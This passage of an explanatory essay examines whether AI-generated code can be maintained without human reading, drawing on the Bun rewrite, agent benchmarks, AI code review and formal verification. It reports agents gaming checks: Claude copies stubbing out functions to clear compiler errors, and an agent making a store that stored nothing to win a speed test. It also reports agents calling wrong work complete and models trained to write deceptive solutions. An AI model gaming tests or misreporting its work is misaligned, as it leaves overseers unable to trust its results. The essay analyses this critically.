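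So an expert on cognitive debt built up some of that debt in a single evening while working on a tool against it. The tool caught the contradiction, but only because she ran the check and took the time to answer its questions. Storey has not yet tested whether tours improve understanding, and plans to compare tours written by people, by AI and by both. She also wants to find out whether people learn more from writing a tour than from following one. If most of the learning comes from writing, a team could not spread understanding just by sharing its tours, and more members would have to write their own.

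## Can software be maintained if nobody has read it?

A team with cognitive debt still has to repair its program when it goes wrong. Suppose the billing program charges some customers two late fees for the same bill. Someone has to find the cause, decide what the program should have done, change the code, and check that everything else still works. The company could rely on a person who understands the code, a coding agent that reads the code from scratch, or a specification from which an agent can regenerate the whole program.

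A person who understands the code may guess the cause from the complaint. They might remember that the program checks for overdue bills again whenever a customer pays part of a bill, and know that nobody meant it to charge twice. This only works if they are still at the company and have kept up with the changes. Sachin Kamdar, a co-founder of the AI start-up Elvex, requires a person to review all of the company's code. Otherwise, he says, something will break and "they're not going to know why it broke". The *New York Times* report that quotes him, republished as The Star's *The Big Bang*, also describes a financial company that went from 25,000 lines of code a month to 250,000 after it adopted an AI coding tool, and soon had a million lines waiting for review. If its reviewers could check only 25,000 lines a month, clearing the backlog would take them more than three years, even if nobody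 wrote any more code.

An agent can read far more code than a person, but it needs a way to reproduce the fault and tests that show whether a repair worked. It also needs a record of what the company wanted, because the code doesn't show whether the second fee is a mistake or a deliberate charge for a missed instalment. Florian Herrengt, a developer quoted by Willison (2026), imagines a team without these things asking AI for the fourth time to fix the same bug. Even Anthropic's model Fable can't find the cause. The person who worked on the feature doesn't know where its data comes from and asks the model, but nobody can tell whether its long, confident answer is true.

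With regeneration, nobody has to find the faulty lines. Someone adds "charge at most one late fee per bill" to the specification, and an agent writes the program again. But the new program has to work with the customer records the old one stored, and wherever the specification leaves a question open, it has to make the same choice the old one made.

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026), from the blog Metadata, raises a further problem. Comparing a program with its specification catches mistakes because people usually write the two separately, so a mistake in one shows up as a disagreement. When an AI model derives the program from the specification, the program repeats the specification's mistakes. If the specification misstates the contract, every regenerated version will match the specification and still charge customers too early, a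 mistake that a programmer who had read the contract might have noticed.

### Changing code that AI helped to write

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI assistance makes code harder for the next developer to change. The experiment began in late 2024 and involved 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The assistant reduced the median completion time by 30.7%. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to new developers, who extended them without AI.

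The new developers took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the previous developer had used AI. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the result is good evidence that AI assistance didn't leave large hidden problems in the code, though it doesn't rule out small differences. The experiment predates the widespread use of coding agents, so the first developers had been closely involved in writing the code, and the second group had to read it to extend it. The result therefore applies to people taking over AI-assisted code, not to software that no person reads.

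Researchers have since built benchmarks for agents that maintain a program by themselves. Older benchmarks give an agent a project written by people, ask for one change, and discard the result, so the agent's score doesn't reflect any trouble the change would cause later. In *SWE-CI* (2026), the agent keeps working on its own code, and each new request comes from comparing that code with a finished version of the project. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites a benchmark by Deng and colleagues that chained agents' work across 98 milestones, with pass rates falling from 80% to 38%. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) cites evidence that agents can report wrong work as complete and then carry on as though it were right, which is likely one reason for the drop.

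A pass rate can fall because agents write code that is hard to build on or just because they leave mistakes behind. To separate the two, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes in each sequence twice, once starting from code in which the project's developers had made the earlier changes and once from code in which the agent had made them itself. Everything else was the same, including the tests, which the agents never saw. With five coding systems and two models, this gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

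In one sequence, an agent's first change split some text into lines incorrectly. The agent reused the faulty logic in its second change, which also failed. When it started from the developers' code instead, it made the second change successfully. The billing program could go wrong in the same way. If an agent mistakenly charges fees from day 30, and someone then asks it to send a warning the day before the fee applies, the warning will also go out a day early.

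| Later changes compared | Success on the agent's own code, relative to the developers' |
|---|---|
| All, counting only the new change | 5.6 points lower |
| All, if the tests for earlier changes must also pass | 14.0 points lower |
| Agent's code already failed earlier tests, counting only the new change | 7.6 points lower |
| Agent's code passed all earlier tests and did not already contain the new change | 2.7 points higher |

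The last difference could easily be due to chance, but a disadvantage of more than half a point is unlikely. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents mainly leave behind mistakes rather than code that is hard to change. Two-thirds of the agents' starting points already failed earlier tests. Only 1.9% of the attempts that began from these ended with every test passing, which is unsurprising because nobody had told the agents about the failures.

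The researchers advise agents to check that all earlier tests still pass before finishing. This is sensible, but it works only if someone has written tests that would catch the mistakes. For 108 of the 300 changes, the project's developers had not added a test that would fail without the change and pass once it was made correctly, so the researchers wrote one. A company that relied on the tests its developers happened to write would have missed many of these failures.

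The projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the developers' version of a typical change affected only 17 lines. Three changes may be too few for bad design to matter. The programmer Alexandru Nedelcu argues that it takes months or years to notice that code is hard to maintain (Nedelcu (2026), in *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*). He thinks this delay is also why training doesn't teach models to write maintainable code, since reinforcement learning needs a reward that developers can measure immediately. Sequences of changes like these could provide part of that reward if developers scored an agent's first change by how well the third one went.

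### The Bun rewrite

The most impressive case of AI maintenance so far is the translation of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude do the translation and describes it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project's success, but his account is unusually open about what went wrong.

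Bun's Zig code often crashed or wasted memory because programmers had released a piece of memory too early, twice or not at all. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. But Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimates that translating them into Rust by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. With Claude, the translation took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of computing at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

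Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and tried the method on three files. He then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the changed code but not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors. Some copies of Claude removed errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject such workarounds. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a language related to JavaScript, so they also worked for the Rust version. On one operating system they made nearly 1.4 million checks. In the two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version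 once every test passed, with none skipped or deleted.

He has since counted 19 regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, programmers use checks that stop a program if something is wrong. In Zig, Bun's check always ran, but the Rust version left it out of the released program to save time. One check also contained code the program needed, which added a file to a list. The released version therefore stopped adding the file, while the version developers use for debugging still worked. In another case, Claude had used a temporary number that cut the limit on file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it. A comment beside the number called it a "stand-in", so somebody reading the file would have had a good chance of noticing.

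Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, compared with these 19 regressions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since 17 June. Willison found a version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code that had not been officially released.

### What new software lacks

The Bun rewrite is in effect a successful regeneration, but from an extraordinarily complete specification. Let old(x) be what the old program does with an input x, and new(x) what the new one does. The translation is right if:

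```
new(x) = old(x)   for every input x, except where old(x) is a fault
```

Running the old program therefore settles almost every question about what the new one should do, including questions nobody thought to ask. If an agent translated the billing program from C to Rust, it could run the C version to find out whether day 30 counts and what happens to fractions of a cent. People would only have to decide the few questions that running it couldn't settle.

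People had read Bun's code, too. Sumner wrote the first version himself, and the translation follows the Zig code so closely that he thinks anyone who understands the old code also understands the new. He read many passages of both side by side. In Naur's terms, the team kept its theory of the program. The rewrite shows that agents can make an enormous change to a program that people understand and have tested thoroughly, but it doesn't show whether they could have done so for a program that nobody understood.

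An agent that writes a new program has no old(x) to compare with, only a request and whatever tests somebody provides. Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026) summarises a talk in which Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described what can go wrong. His colleagues asked an agent to build a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. They wanted it to be as fast as possible, and one version was six times faster than any before it. Their speed test calculated each value from its name by a fixed formula. The faster program no longer stored anything and instead used the formula to recalculate each value when the test requested it.

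Stoica concludes that people always intend more than they write in a prompt. Hardly anybody would think to specify that a program for storing values must store them. A person reading the code would see the problem at once, but so would anyone who saved a value of their own choosing and tried to retrieve it. If the team had been replacing an existing key-value store, comparing the two on ordinary data would have exposed the problem.

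### Did AI-written code cause the failures at Amazon and in ParticleDB?

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure during which customers could not check out or see prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays *Financial Times* and CNBC reports on internal documents. One draft named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents over several months, but someone deleted this before the meeting to discuss it. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established, and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. The trade magazine Canadian Occupational Safety also reported a 90-day code safety reset, in *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*.

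Amazon disputes the explanation. It has said publicly that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread so far, and denies that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

The public evidence doesn't establish that AI-written code caused any of these outages. Amazon has an interest in denying it, and the deleted line suggests that somebody inside the company saw a pattern. But the line came from a draft written before a meeting, not from an investigation, and "GenAI-assisted" could describe an engineer who asked for advice as well as an agent that wrote the code. A company might also tighten its rules after any bad week. Even on Amazon's account, though, the incident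 shows a weakness of relying on AI to understand a system. The tool could only be as accurate as the documents it read, and the engineer apparently didn't know enough to spot the mistake.

The software company Orkes paid the testing firm Jepsen to examine ParticleDB, its new database for AI applications. *ParticleDB 1.1.4* (Kingsbury, 2026) reports 96 issues. Deleted tables came back in a distorted form, text turned into numbers, and some rows could not be deleted. Most issues appeared with one server and one user, without any equipment failure. By the last version Jepsen tested, all but ten seemed resolved, but the database still lost data it had confirmed as saved, in its default mode and during normal operation. Orkes says a later version fixes the rest.

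Jepsen describes ParticleDB as "built for and with AI", but that description doesn't show how much of the code AI wrote, whether anyone read it, or whether a human team in the same hurry would have done better. Jepsen also found serious faults in Orkes's older product Conductor, which could mark a job as completed without running it, so the company's methods may matter as much as its use of AI.

The programmer Senko Rašić takes this view in *We're all bad at writing software* (2026), written partly in response to the ParticleDB report. He trusts neither AI models nor people to write correct code, and thinks software is good to the extent that its makers follow good practice, such as exhaustive testing. Many people's experience of human-written software supports him. But his argument doesn't show that testing makes up for nobody having read the code. Faults that appear with a single user are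 among the easiest to find by testing, so ParticleDB mainly shows what happens when software is released without enough testing.

The report also shows a problem with regenerating such a program from its documents. The database had several settings for how carefully it saved data. The public documentation said that `sync` was safer than `groupsync`, while an internal guide said they were equally safe. An agent working from these texts would have had to choose which to follow, and nobody could have said whether losing data under `groupsync` after a power cut was a fault or intended. ParticleDB's home page advertised a formal proof, but Kingsbury notes that the specification behind it was not available during the tests, so it was unclear what had been proved.

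### When the model is unavailable

A company that relies on AI to read its code needs continued access to that AI. Lawfare reported in October that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. One of them was Fable, which Sumner had used for much of the Bun rewrite. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes meeting him while Fable was unavailable, when he did not want to say much about the project.

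Anthropic started shipping the Rust version of Bun in Claude Code five days after the withdrawal, and by Sumner's account hardly anyone noticed the change. A program keeps running without the model that wrote it, but the danger is that a fault appears while the model is unavailable. Bun's team could have repaired one by hand, because they knew the code. If a company's billing program had started charging every customer twice on 13 June, and nobody had read the code, the company would have had to use another model or wait 18 days.

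Usually the company could switch to another model, such as a competitor's, an older one, or one kept on its own computers, which no government or supplier can switch off remotely. But the withdrawal affected Anthropic's strongest models, so the replacement might be weaker. This gives companies a reason to keep code simple and conventional beyond the small token savings from tidy code. If only the best model can follow a program, a company that loses access to that model cannot repair the program. A company could test for this a few times a year by planting a fault in a copy of its program and asking a different model, or a person, to fix it.

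Regenerating the code is even riskier. Another model given the same specification would probably fill many of its gaps differently, so changing suppliers could noticeably change customers' bills.

### Old programs whose authors are gone

Companies already depend on programs whose authors have retired or died. Naur would have called many of these programs dead, yet they still calculate salaries and pensions. Software that nobody has ever read may still cause more trouble than software that people once knew and have since forgotten.

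The comparison is fair in that there is nobody to ask in either case. But an old program has had years of use. If a payroll program has run for 30 years, employees have complained about most of its mistakes, and somebody has corrected them or found a way around them. Its past results are a reference like the one the Bun team had, and agents could use them to repair or translate it. People also had reasons for the decisions in the old code, which a contract or a law from the time may still explain, while an agent's choices may have no such reason.

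Owners can also protect an old program by leaving it alone. Its faults are mostly known, and changes are rare enough that people can prepare for each one. Teams that use coding agents tend to change their programs every day, so a mistake may have other code built on top of it before a customer complains. Pan's agents ran into this kind of problem after one or two changes.

A new program can build a similar reference over time. The company could store the inputs and results of every billing run from the first day, then run each new version on the same inputs and compare the results before using it. Someone would still have to check a sample of the early bills against the contracts. Otherwise the company would keep the double late fee on file as an example of correct behaviour, and an agent that later removed the extra fee would appear to have broken the program.

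## What can people check instead of reading the code?

A company that replays old billing runs on each new version of its program is already checking the program without reading the code. It could also have a second AI model review the code, ask a model to explain it, or require a mathematical proof that the code is correct. Whether these checks can replace reading depends on what people got from reading besides finding bugs.

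### What reviewers contributed

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013), the Microsoft study that Osmani cites, asked 873 programmers why they review code. The most common answer was finding defects, which 44% ranked first. But only 78 of the review comments in the sample (14%) were about defects, and most of those pointed out simple mistakes, such as a wrong condition. Six of the 78 were about high-level problems and five were about security.

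The largest group of comments, 29%, suggested improvements that had nothing to do with correctness, such as removing unused code or making the code easier to read. The second largest group was questions about what a change was for, and the answers to them. Only 12 comments explicitly pointed the author to something to learn from, though much of what people learn from a review never appears in a comment.

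We can't conclude from the 14% that reading is a poor way to find defects, because Bacchelli and Bird sampled only discussions with at least two comments. That leaves out every case where a reviewer pointed out a mistake and the author fixed it without replying. One comment that stops a company from overcharging all its customers is also more valuable than fifty about layout. But the programmers said finding defects took more understanding than anything else they did in a review. 82% of them said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which was typically deeper and more likely to expose subtle faults. So reading works best when the reader already has some of what Naur called the theory of the program.

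Reading the code caught some mistakes, but it also made someone ask why a change was necessary and meant that at least two people knew the code. The possible substitutes are mostly ways to catch mistakes.

### How much do passing tests prove?

Suppose a test picks a real bill at random, has the program calculate the late fee and compares the result with the correct one. Let p be the share of bills that the program gets wrong. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, that chance is about 5%. When 3,000 tests have all passed, we can therefore be 95% confident that the program gets no more than about one bill in a thousand wrong. For other numbers of tests, the upper limit follows from the same equation:

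```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05   gives   p ≈ 3/n
```

A computer can quickly run three million such tests on a billing program, and if all of them pass, the limit falls to one wrong bill in a million. Working out the right answers is harder, and somebody has to do it for each new kind of contract.

By this formula, testing can take impractically long when software has to run in real time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the usual requirement for airliners as less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing would mean running the system for three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Even 10,000 copies running side by side would need 34 years. The requirement is reasonable because, at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have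 about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA for a system that is allowed to fail only once in ten billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait 1,141,550 years on average to see the first failure. Butler and Finelli conclude that testing alone cannot establish such reliability. This is one reason aviation rules also govern how people develop the software.

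Littlewood and Strigini argue that if all we know about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the common ones appear first. In one system they analysed, the total testing time grew from 22 to 70 times the average time between failures that the testers had achieved. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

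### Failures that wait for a trigger

The limit of 3/n holds only if the tests resemble real use. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an urgent order about the Boeing 787 (Federal Register, 2015). A software counter in each main generator's control unit overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which put the unit into a failsafe mode. If an airline had switched on all four units together, the aircraft would have lost all its alternating current, even in flight. The order required airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days.

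The order does not state what the counter measured. It was probably hundredths of a second, because a common type of 32-bit counter would reach its limit after 248.55 days at that rate.

A million ten-hour tests, each starting with the power off, would all have passed. From those results, the formula would have put the failure rate below one in three million hours, although failure was certain on day 248. Someone reading the code could have asked at once what happens when the counter is full. But Boeing found the fault through laboratory testing, and anyone who reviewed the code before the aircraft entered service had missed it.

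People can also build in a trigger on purpose. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that turned on the full emissions controls only when it detected an emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed. More laboratory tests would not have helped, because the software would have detected those too.

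A dishonest programmer, or an agent following a hidden instruction, could make the billing program waive the fee whenever the balance is exactly $48,317.17. Three million random bills might not include one such balance. The formula is still correct, because the failure is rare in ordinary use, but anyone who knows the trigger can cause it at will. Anyone who read that line of code would immediately find it suspicious. Testing tools can list the lines that no test has run, so that somebody reads at least those.

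### A second model as reviewer

Shavit expects people to rely on AI tools for checking, and AI companies already do this on a large scale. Anthropic has a team of agents look for bugs in nearly every change to its code, confirm them, and rank them by severity, though a person still has to approve each change. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the agents warned that a routine-looking change to a single line would break the login check for a live service. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem.

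Neither percentage measures how many bugs the agents miss. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* comes closer by analyzing bugs that caused past incidents on claude.ai. An automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of these bugs. That is a substantial gain, since all of them had got past Anthropic's existing checks, but the agents would still have missed about two-thirds. Anthropic sells the reviewer and does not report how many false alarms it would have raised in this analysis.

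Independent figures are less favorable. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents. The adopted AI suggestions also came with larger increases in code size and complexity than the adopted human ones.

But the AI agents made so many more suggestions that developers adopted similar numbers from each, about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. Whether the agents saved effort depends on how long developers spent on the roughly 73,000 AI suggestions they did not adopt. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because a developer may skip a correct suggestion that isn't worth the trouble, or solve the problem differently. The data also end in November 2025, before Anthropic released its reviewer, and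 cover tools from many companies.

The AI and human reviewers also commented on different things. More than 95% of the AI comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. People did this too, but in 31% of their comments on human-written code they were trying to understand it, for example by asking why the author was removing something. In the billing program, an agent might notice that the code drops fractions of a cent, while a colleague might ask why the fee starts on day 31. An agent could be told to ask such questions too, but somebody would still need to know the answers.

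Zhong and colleagues say little about AI reviewing AI. Only 928 of the conversations were of this kind, and in 94% of those the agent reviewed its own code. Research on safety-critical software gives a reason for caution. Engineers have had separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that the versions fail together more often than they would by chance, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

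Two AI models trained on much the same code may miss even more of the same mistakes. A reviewing model that misses one in ten human mistakes may therefore miss more than one in ten of another model's. A company can reduce this overlap by using a different developer's model as the reviewer and giving it the customer's contract rather than the first model's reasoning. It could measure how well this works by planting known mistakes in the code and counting how many the reviewer finds.

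### Explanations on request

Geoffrey Huntley proposes that people read an explanation of the code and leave the code itself to machines. He argues that forty years of design decisions in computing assumed a person would read, write or operate the system, and that those decisions are open to change once no person does. For the obscure Haskell function that sorts letters alphabetically, he suggests asking a model to explain it as if to his son or daughter, with Python for reference. The model's answer includes a Python version with functions called `flip`, `one_pass` and `tidy_up`.

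So his method does produce readable source code, but only when somebody asks for it. This can save a lot of work, since nobody has to keep the original tidy. The reader then depends on the explanation being correct, and even this one is slightly wrong. Haskell compares characters by their numeric codes, in which all capitals come before all small letters, so the function turns "aB" into "Ba". The Python version also calls itself once for each letter, and Python normally stops a program after about 1,000 nested calls. It would therefore crash on a long text that the Haskell function can handle.

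Changing one character of the original would do more damage. The function swaps two neighbouring letters if `x > y`, meaning they are in the wrong order. With `x >= y`, it would also swap equal letters, so it would still sort "cat" but would swap the two l's in "hello" forever. A model that recognised the pattern of a sort could easily give the same explanation for both versions, just as human readers sometimes stop reading at a familiar beacon.

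A reader can catch a wrong explanation by working out what it predicts and testing that. Anyone who typed in "hello" or "aB" would find these errors without knowing Haskell. A computer can also run the original and the Python version on thousands of texts and compare the results. In the billing program, the explanation "the fee starts on day 31" predicts no fee on day 30, which is quick to check.

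Readers can test an explanation by running the program if the explanation is exact and describes what the program does. If it says the fee starts on day 31 because of an agreement with a hospital group, running the program won't show whether the agreement exists, so the reader has to look for it. The reader also can't test what the explanation leaves out. "The program charges 5% after 30 days" would be a reasonable summary of code that makes an exception for $48,317.17, and the reader would have no reason to try that amount.

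Training could make explanations easier to check, but it can also make them more persuasive. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only to get the right answers to primary-school maths problems could make its solutions harder to follow. They then trained a small model to judge whether solutions were correct, and a larger one to write them. The larger model was rewarded in one role for correct solutions that the small model accepted, and in another for wrong solutions that it accepted.

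As training went on, people with little time became better at judging the honest solutions and worse at judging the deceptive ones. The experiment used older models and easy problems, and the researchers always knew the right answer. Developers can often find out what code does by running it, so similar training might improve explanations of a program's behaviour. It would be harder to apply this training to explanations of why somebody chose 30 days.

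### Proofs

Tests cover a sample of inputs, while a proof covers all of them. In formal verification, someone writes a specification in logic, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it. For the late fee in whole cents, with d days overdue and a balance of b cents that is not negative, the specification could be:

```
fee(d, b) = 5 × b / 100, without the fraction   if d > 30
fee(d, b) = 0                                    if d ≤ 30
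```

A program with a hidden exception for one balance would not meet this specification, so nobody could prove it correct. Nobody could prove the `lateFeeCents` function correct as it stands, either. On most computers, an int in C can be no larger than 2,147,483,647, and the function multiplies the balance by 5 before dividing by 100. If a customer owes more than about $4.29 million, the product is too large, and C does not define what happens. Most readers would miss this, and three million tests with ordinary bills would not reveal it.

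The best-known verified program is seL4, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what other programs can do with the computer's memory. The paper *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a proof that the program's C code behaves according to an abstract specification. According to the research group Trustworthy Systems, the proof covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C and is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified code. The whole project, including the design and much new research, took about 25 person-years.

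The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some assembly code were correct. For some processors, the proofs now extend to the binary, so they no longer depend on the compiler. The seL4 project says that the binary does what the specification describes "and nothing more", which rules out secret extra functions. The project's *What the Proofs Assume* argues that people can examine a short list of assumptions much more easily than thousands of lines of code.

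But the project warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Littlewood and Strigini made a related objection in 1993, that a proof is about a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not the product in the real world. For example, a proof about the Boeing 787's control units would have exposed the fault only if it had treated the counter as a number with a limit. Littlewood and Strigini also knew of no practical problem for which proofs gave almost complete assurance. The proofs of seL4 and the compiler CompCert have since made that view look too pessimistic for small, critical programs, but the objection about formal descriptions still applies.

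Twenty-five person-years of work is far too much for most companies, but AI models are reducing the amount needed. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, but only 27% in Lean, where they had to write more of the proof themselves. Most of the tasks were small, and the models have improved since.

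*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, describes a larger example from early 2026. Claude rewrote the widely used compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance. It also proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. Nobody has to trust Claude on this, because the proof checker would reject a faulty proof.

People still have to read the statement that the model proved. A pair of programs that leave every file unchanged would also satisfy the statement about zlib, since "decompressing" the "compressed" file gives back the original. To rule them out, someone has to notice the gap and add a requirement, such as that the compressed files follow the standard format. Similarly, "no bill ever gets more than one late fee" would rule out the double charge in the billing program, wherever in the code it came from,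 but a program that never charges anyone would also meet that requirement. When a company advertises a proof without publishing the specification, as with ParticleDB, customers can't tell what the company has promised them.

Reading the specification saves time if it is much shorter than the program. The rule about double charges is one sentence, while the code that could break it may be spread over thousands of lines. But the specification of the fee is as long as the function, so a reader gains little by reading it instead. Many things that people want from software, such as an invoice that customers find clear, can't be stated in logic.

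If AI also writes the specification, someone must check it against the contract. This is the same task as checking `lateFee` against the contract, and it depends just as much on good names.

### When readable source code isn't enough

Reading has a weakness of its own, which Ken Thompson, who co-created the operating system Unix, demonstrated in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program too, and programmers normally use the existing version of a C compiler to compile the next. Thompson showed how someone could exploit this:

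1. He changes the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password of his own. The source code of the password program stays clean.
2. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code would notice this. So he makes a second change, which recognises when the compiler is compiling a new version of itself and inserts both changes again.
3. He compiles the compiler once and then deletes both changes from its source code.

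From then on, people can read the source code of the password program and the compiler without finding anything wrong. The secret password survives in the compiler's binary, which passes it on to every new version. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes a program safe if we can't trust the people who made the tools.

It is possible to detect a compiler that secretly adds code to the programs it compiles. David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation describes a test that uses a second compiler with a different origin. The second compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting compiler then compiles that same source code again. If nothing has been tampered with and the process is fully repeatable, the final binary matches the suspect compiler's binary bit for bit. A mismatch needs to be explained, and the test misses the trick only if the second compiler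 contains it too. A proof about a binary, such as seL4's, would also expose a function that a compiler had secretly added, as long as the proof checker and the processor can be trusted.

Thompson's attack takes skill and a lot of access, and most companies face more ordinary dangers. But coding agents can now change compilers, tests and checking tools as easily as the program itself. If the same agent can edit both the billing program and its tests, passing the tests is little evidence that the program is correct. A company could at least keep its checking tools where the agents cannot change them, as StrongDM did with many of its tests.

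### Choosing what to leave unread

Addy Osmani used to advise people to review every line of AI-generated code. He now thinks that every change needs some review, and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that nobody has to read every line. How quickly a team can stop reading depends, according to Osmani, on what it costs to check work that nobody has read and what it costs to undo a failure that the checks miss. These costs can vary widely within one program:

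| Change to the billing program | How to check it without reading | How to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| New layout for the invoice page | Look at the page | Restore the old layout |
| Faster calculation of late fees | Compare the results with those for past bills | Refund the customers |
| Fees for a new type of contract | Work out sample bills by hand | Refund the customers |
| Deletion of former customers' records | Try it on a copy | Restore a backup, if one exists |

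By this rule, people have little reason to read the layout code but good reason to read the code that deletes records. A mistake in the code that controls an aircraft can cause a crash, which nobody can undo.

*The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it*, a post on the programming blog threedots.tech, insists that the person accountable for code in serious use must read and understand it. The post describes a seemingly simple feature that grew to 50,000 lines of AI-generated code and appeared to work. The author would have released it at once in a side project, but says that reading only the tests would mean hoping the agents had not forgotten any special cases. For the visible part of an application, though, the author often leaves the code unread as long as the result looks good and works. Both writers would read more where failure would do more harm, and they differ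 mainly in how often they think other checks are enough.

To apply either view, someone has to know what a change could break, and that isn't always obvious. The single line that would have disabled a login check at Anthropic looked as if it could do little harm. Parnas's modules have a new use here, because they can limit what a mistake affects. If the code for the invoice page can read customers' balances but can't change them, a mistake there may display a wrong amount but can't alter what anyone owes. The company can then leave that code unread with some confidence, provided that somebody has read the code that enforces the restriction.

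## Which laws and safety rules assume that people can read code?

Companies aren't always free to decide that nobody needs to read their code. Some licences require a company to give other people the source code, aviation regulators expect it to account for every line, and a court may let a defendant's experts inspect the code. American judges have also treated source code as speech because people read it. The people who made these rules could mostly assume that a person had written the code. Some of the rules depend on a human reader, while others require only good evidence of what the program does.

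### Code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper, in C source code, and in English instructions that followed the code almost word for word. The US State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed a licence to export any of the three. The department exempted the paper only after he sued. Under later rules, putting encryption code on the internet counted as exporting it, but printing it in a book generally did not.

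In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for Bernstein. Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, reasoned that source code is "meant to be read and understood by humans", since a computer can't use it until a compiler has translated it. Cryptographers use it to state ideas exactly, as mathematicians use equations. Harold Abelson, a witness whose textbook advises programmers to write for people to read, pointed out that the definition of a square root doesn't tell anyone how to find one. One ancient method is to guess, divide the number by the guess, average the guess and the result, and repeat with that average. For the square root of 2, a first guess of 1 gives 1.5, then about 1.417. A programming language lets people write down and discuss such methods precisely. Bernstein's own code lacked a part it needed to encrypt anything, so it was more useful to a reader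 than to a computer.

The government objected that source code, unlike a recipe, can control a machine without telling its user anything. Fletcher answered that text doesn't lose its protection because it has a function. She said computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this shouldn't allow the government to license speech in advance. The dissenting judge, T. G. Nelson, thought that most people who exported encryption code wanted to encrypt messages, and that few people could read the code.

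The most famous opinion treating code as speech is not a binding precedent. Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew it that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules, and the appeals court sent the case back, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein lost in 2003 because he could no longer show that the rules threatened him. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) explains that the government had promised not to enforce several of them, and that the judge never decided whether they were constitutional.

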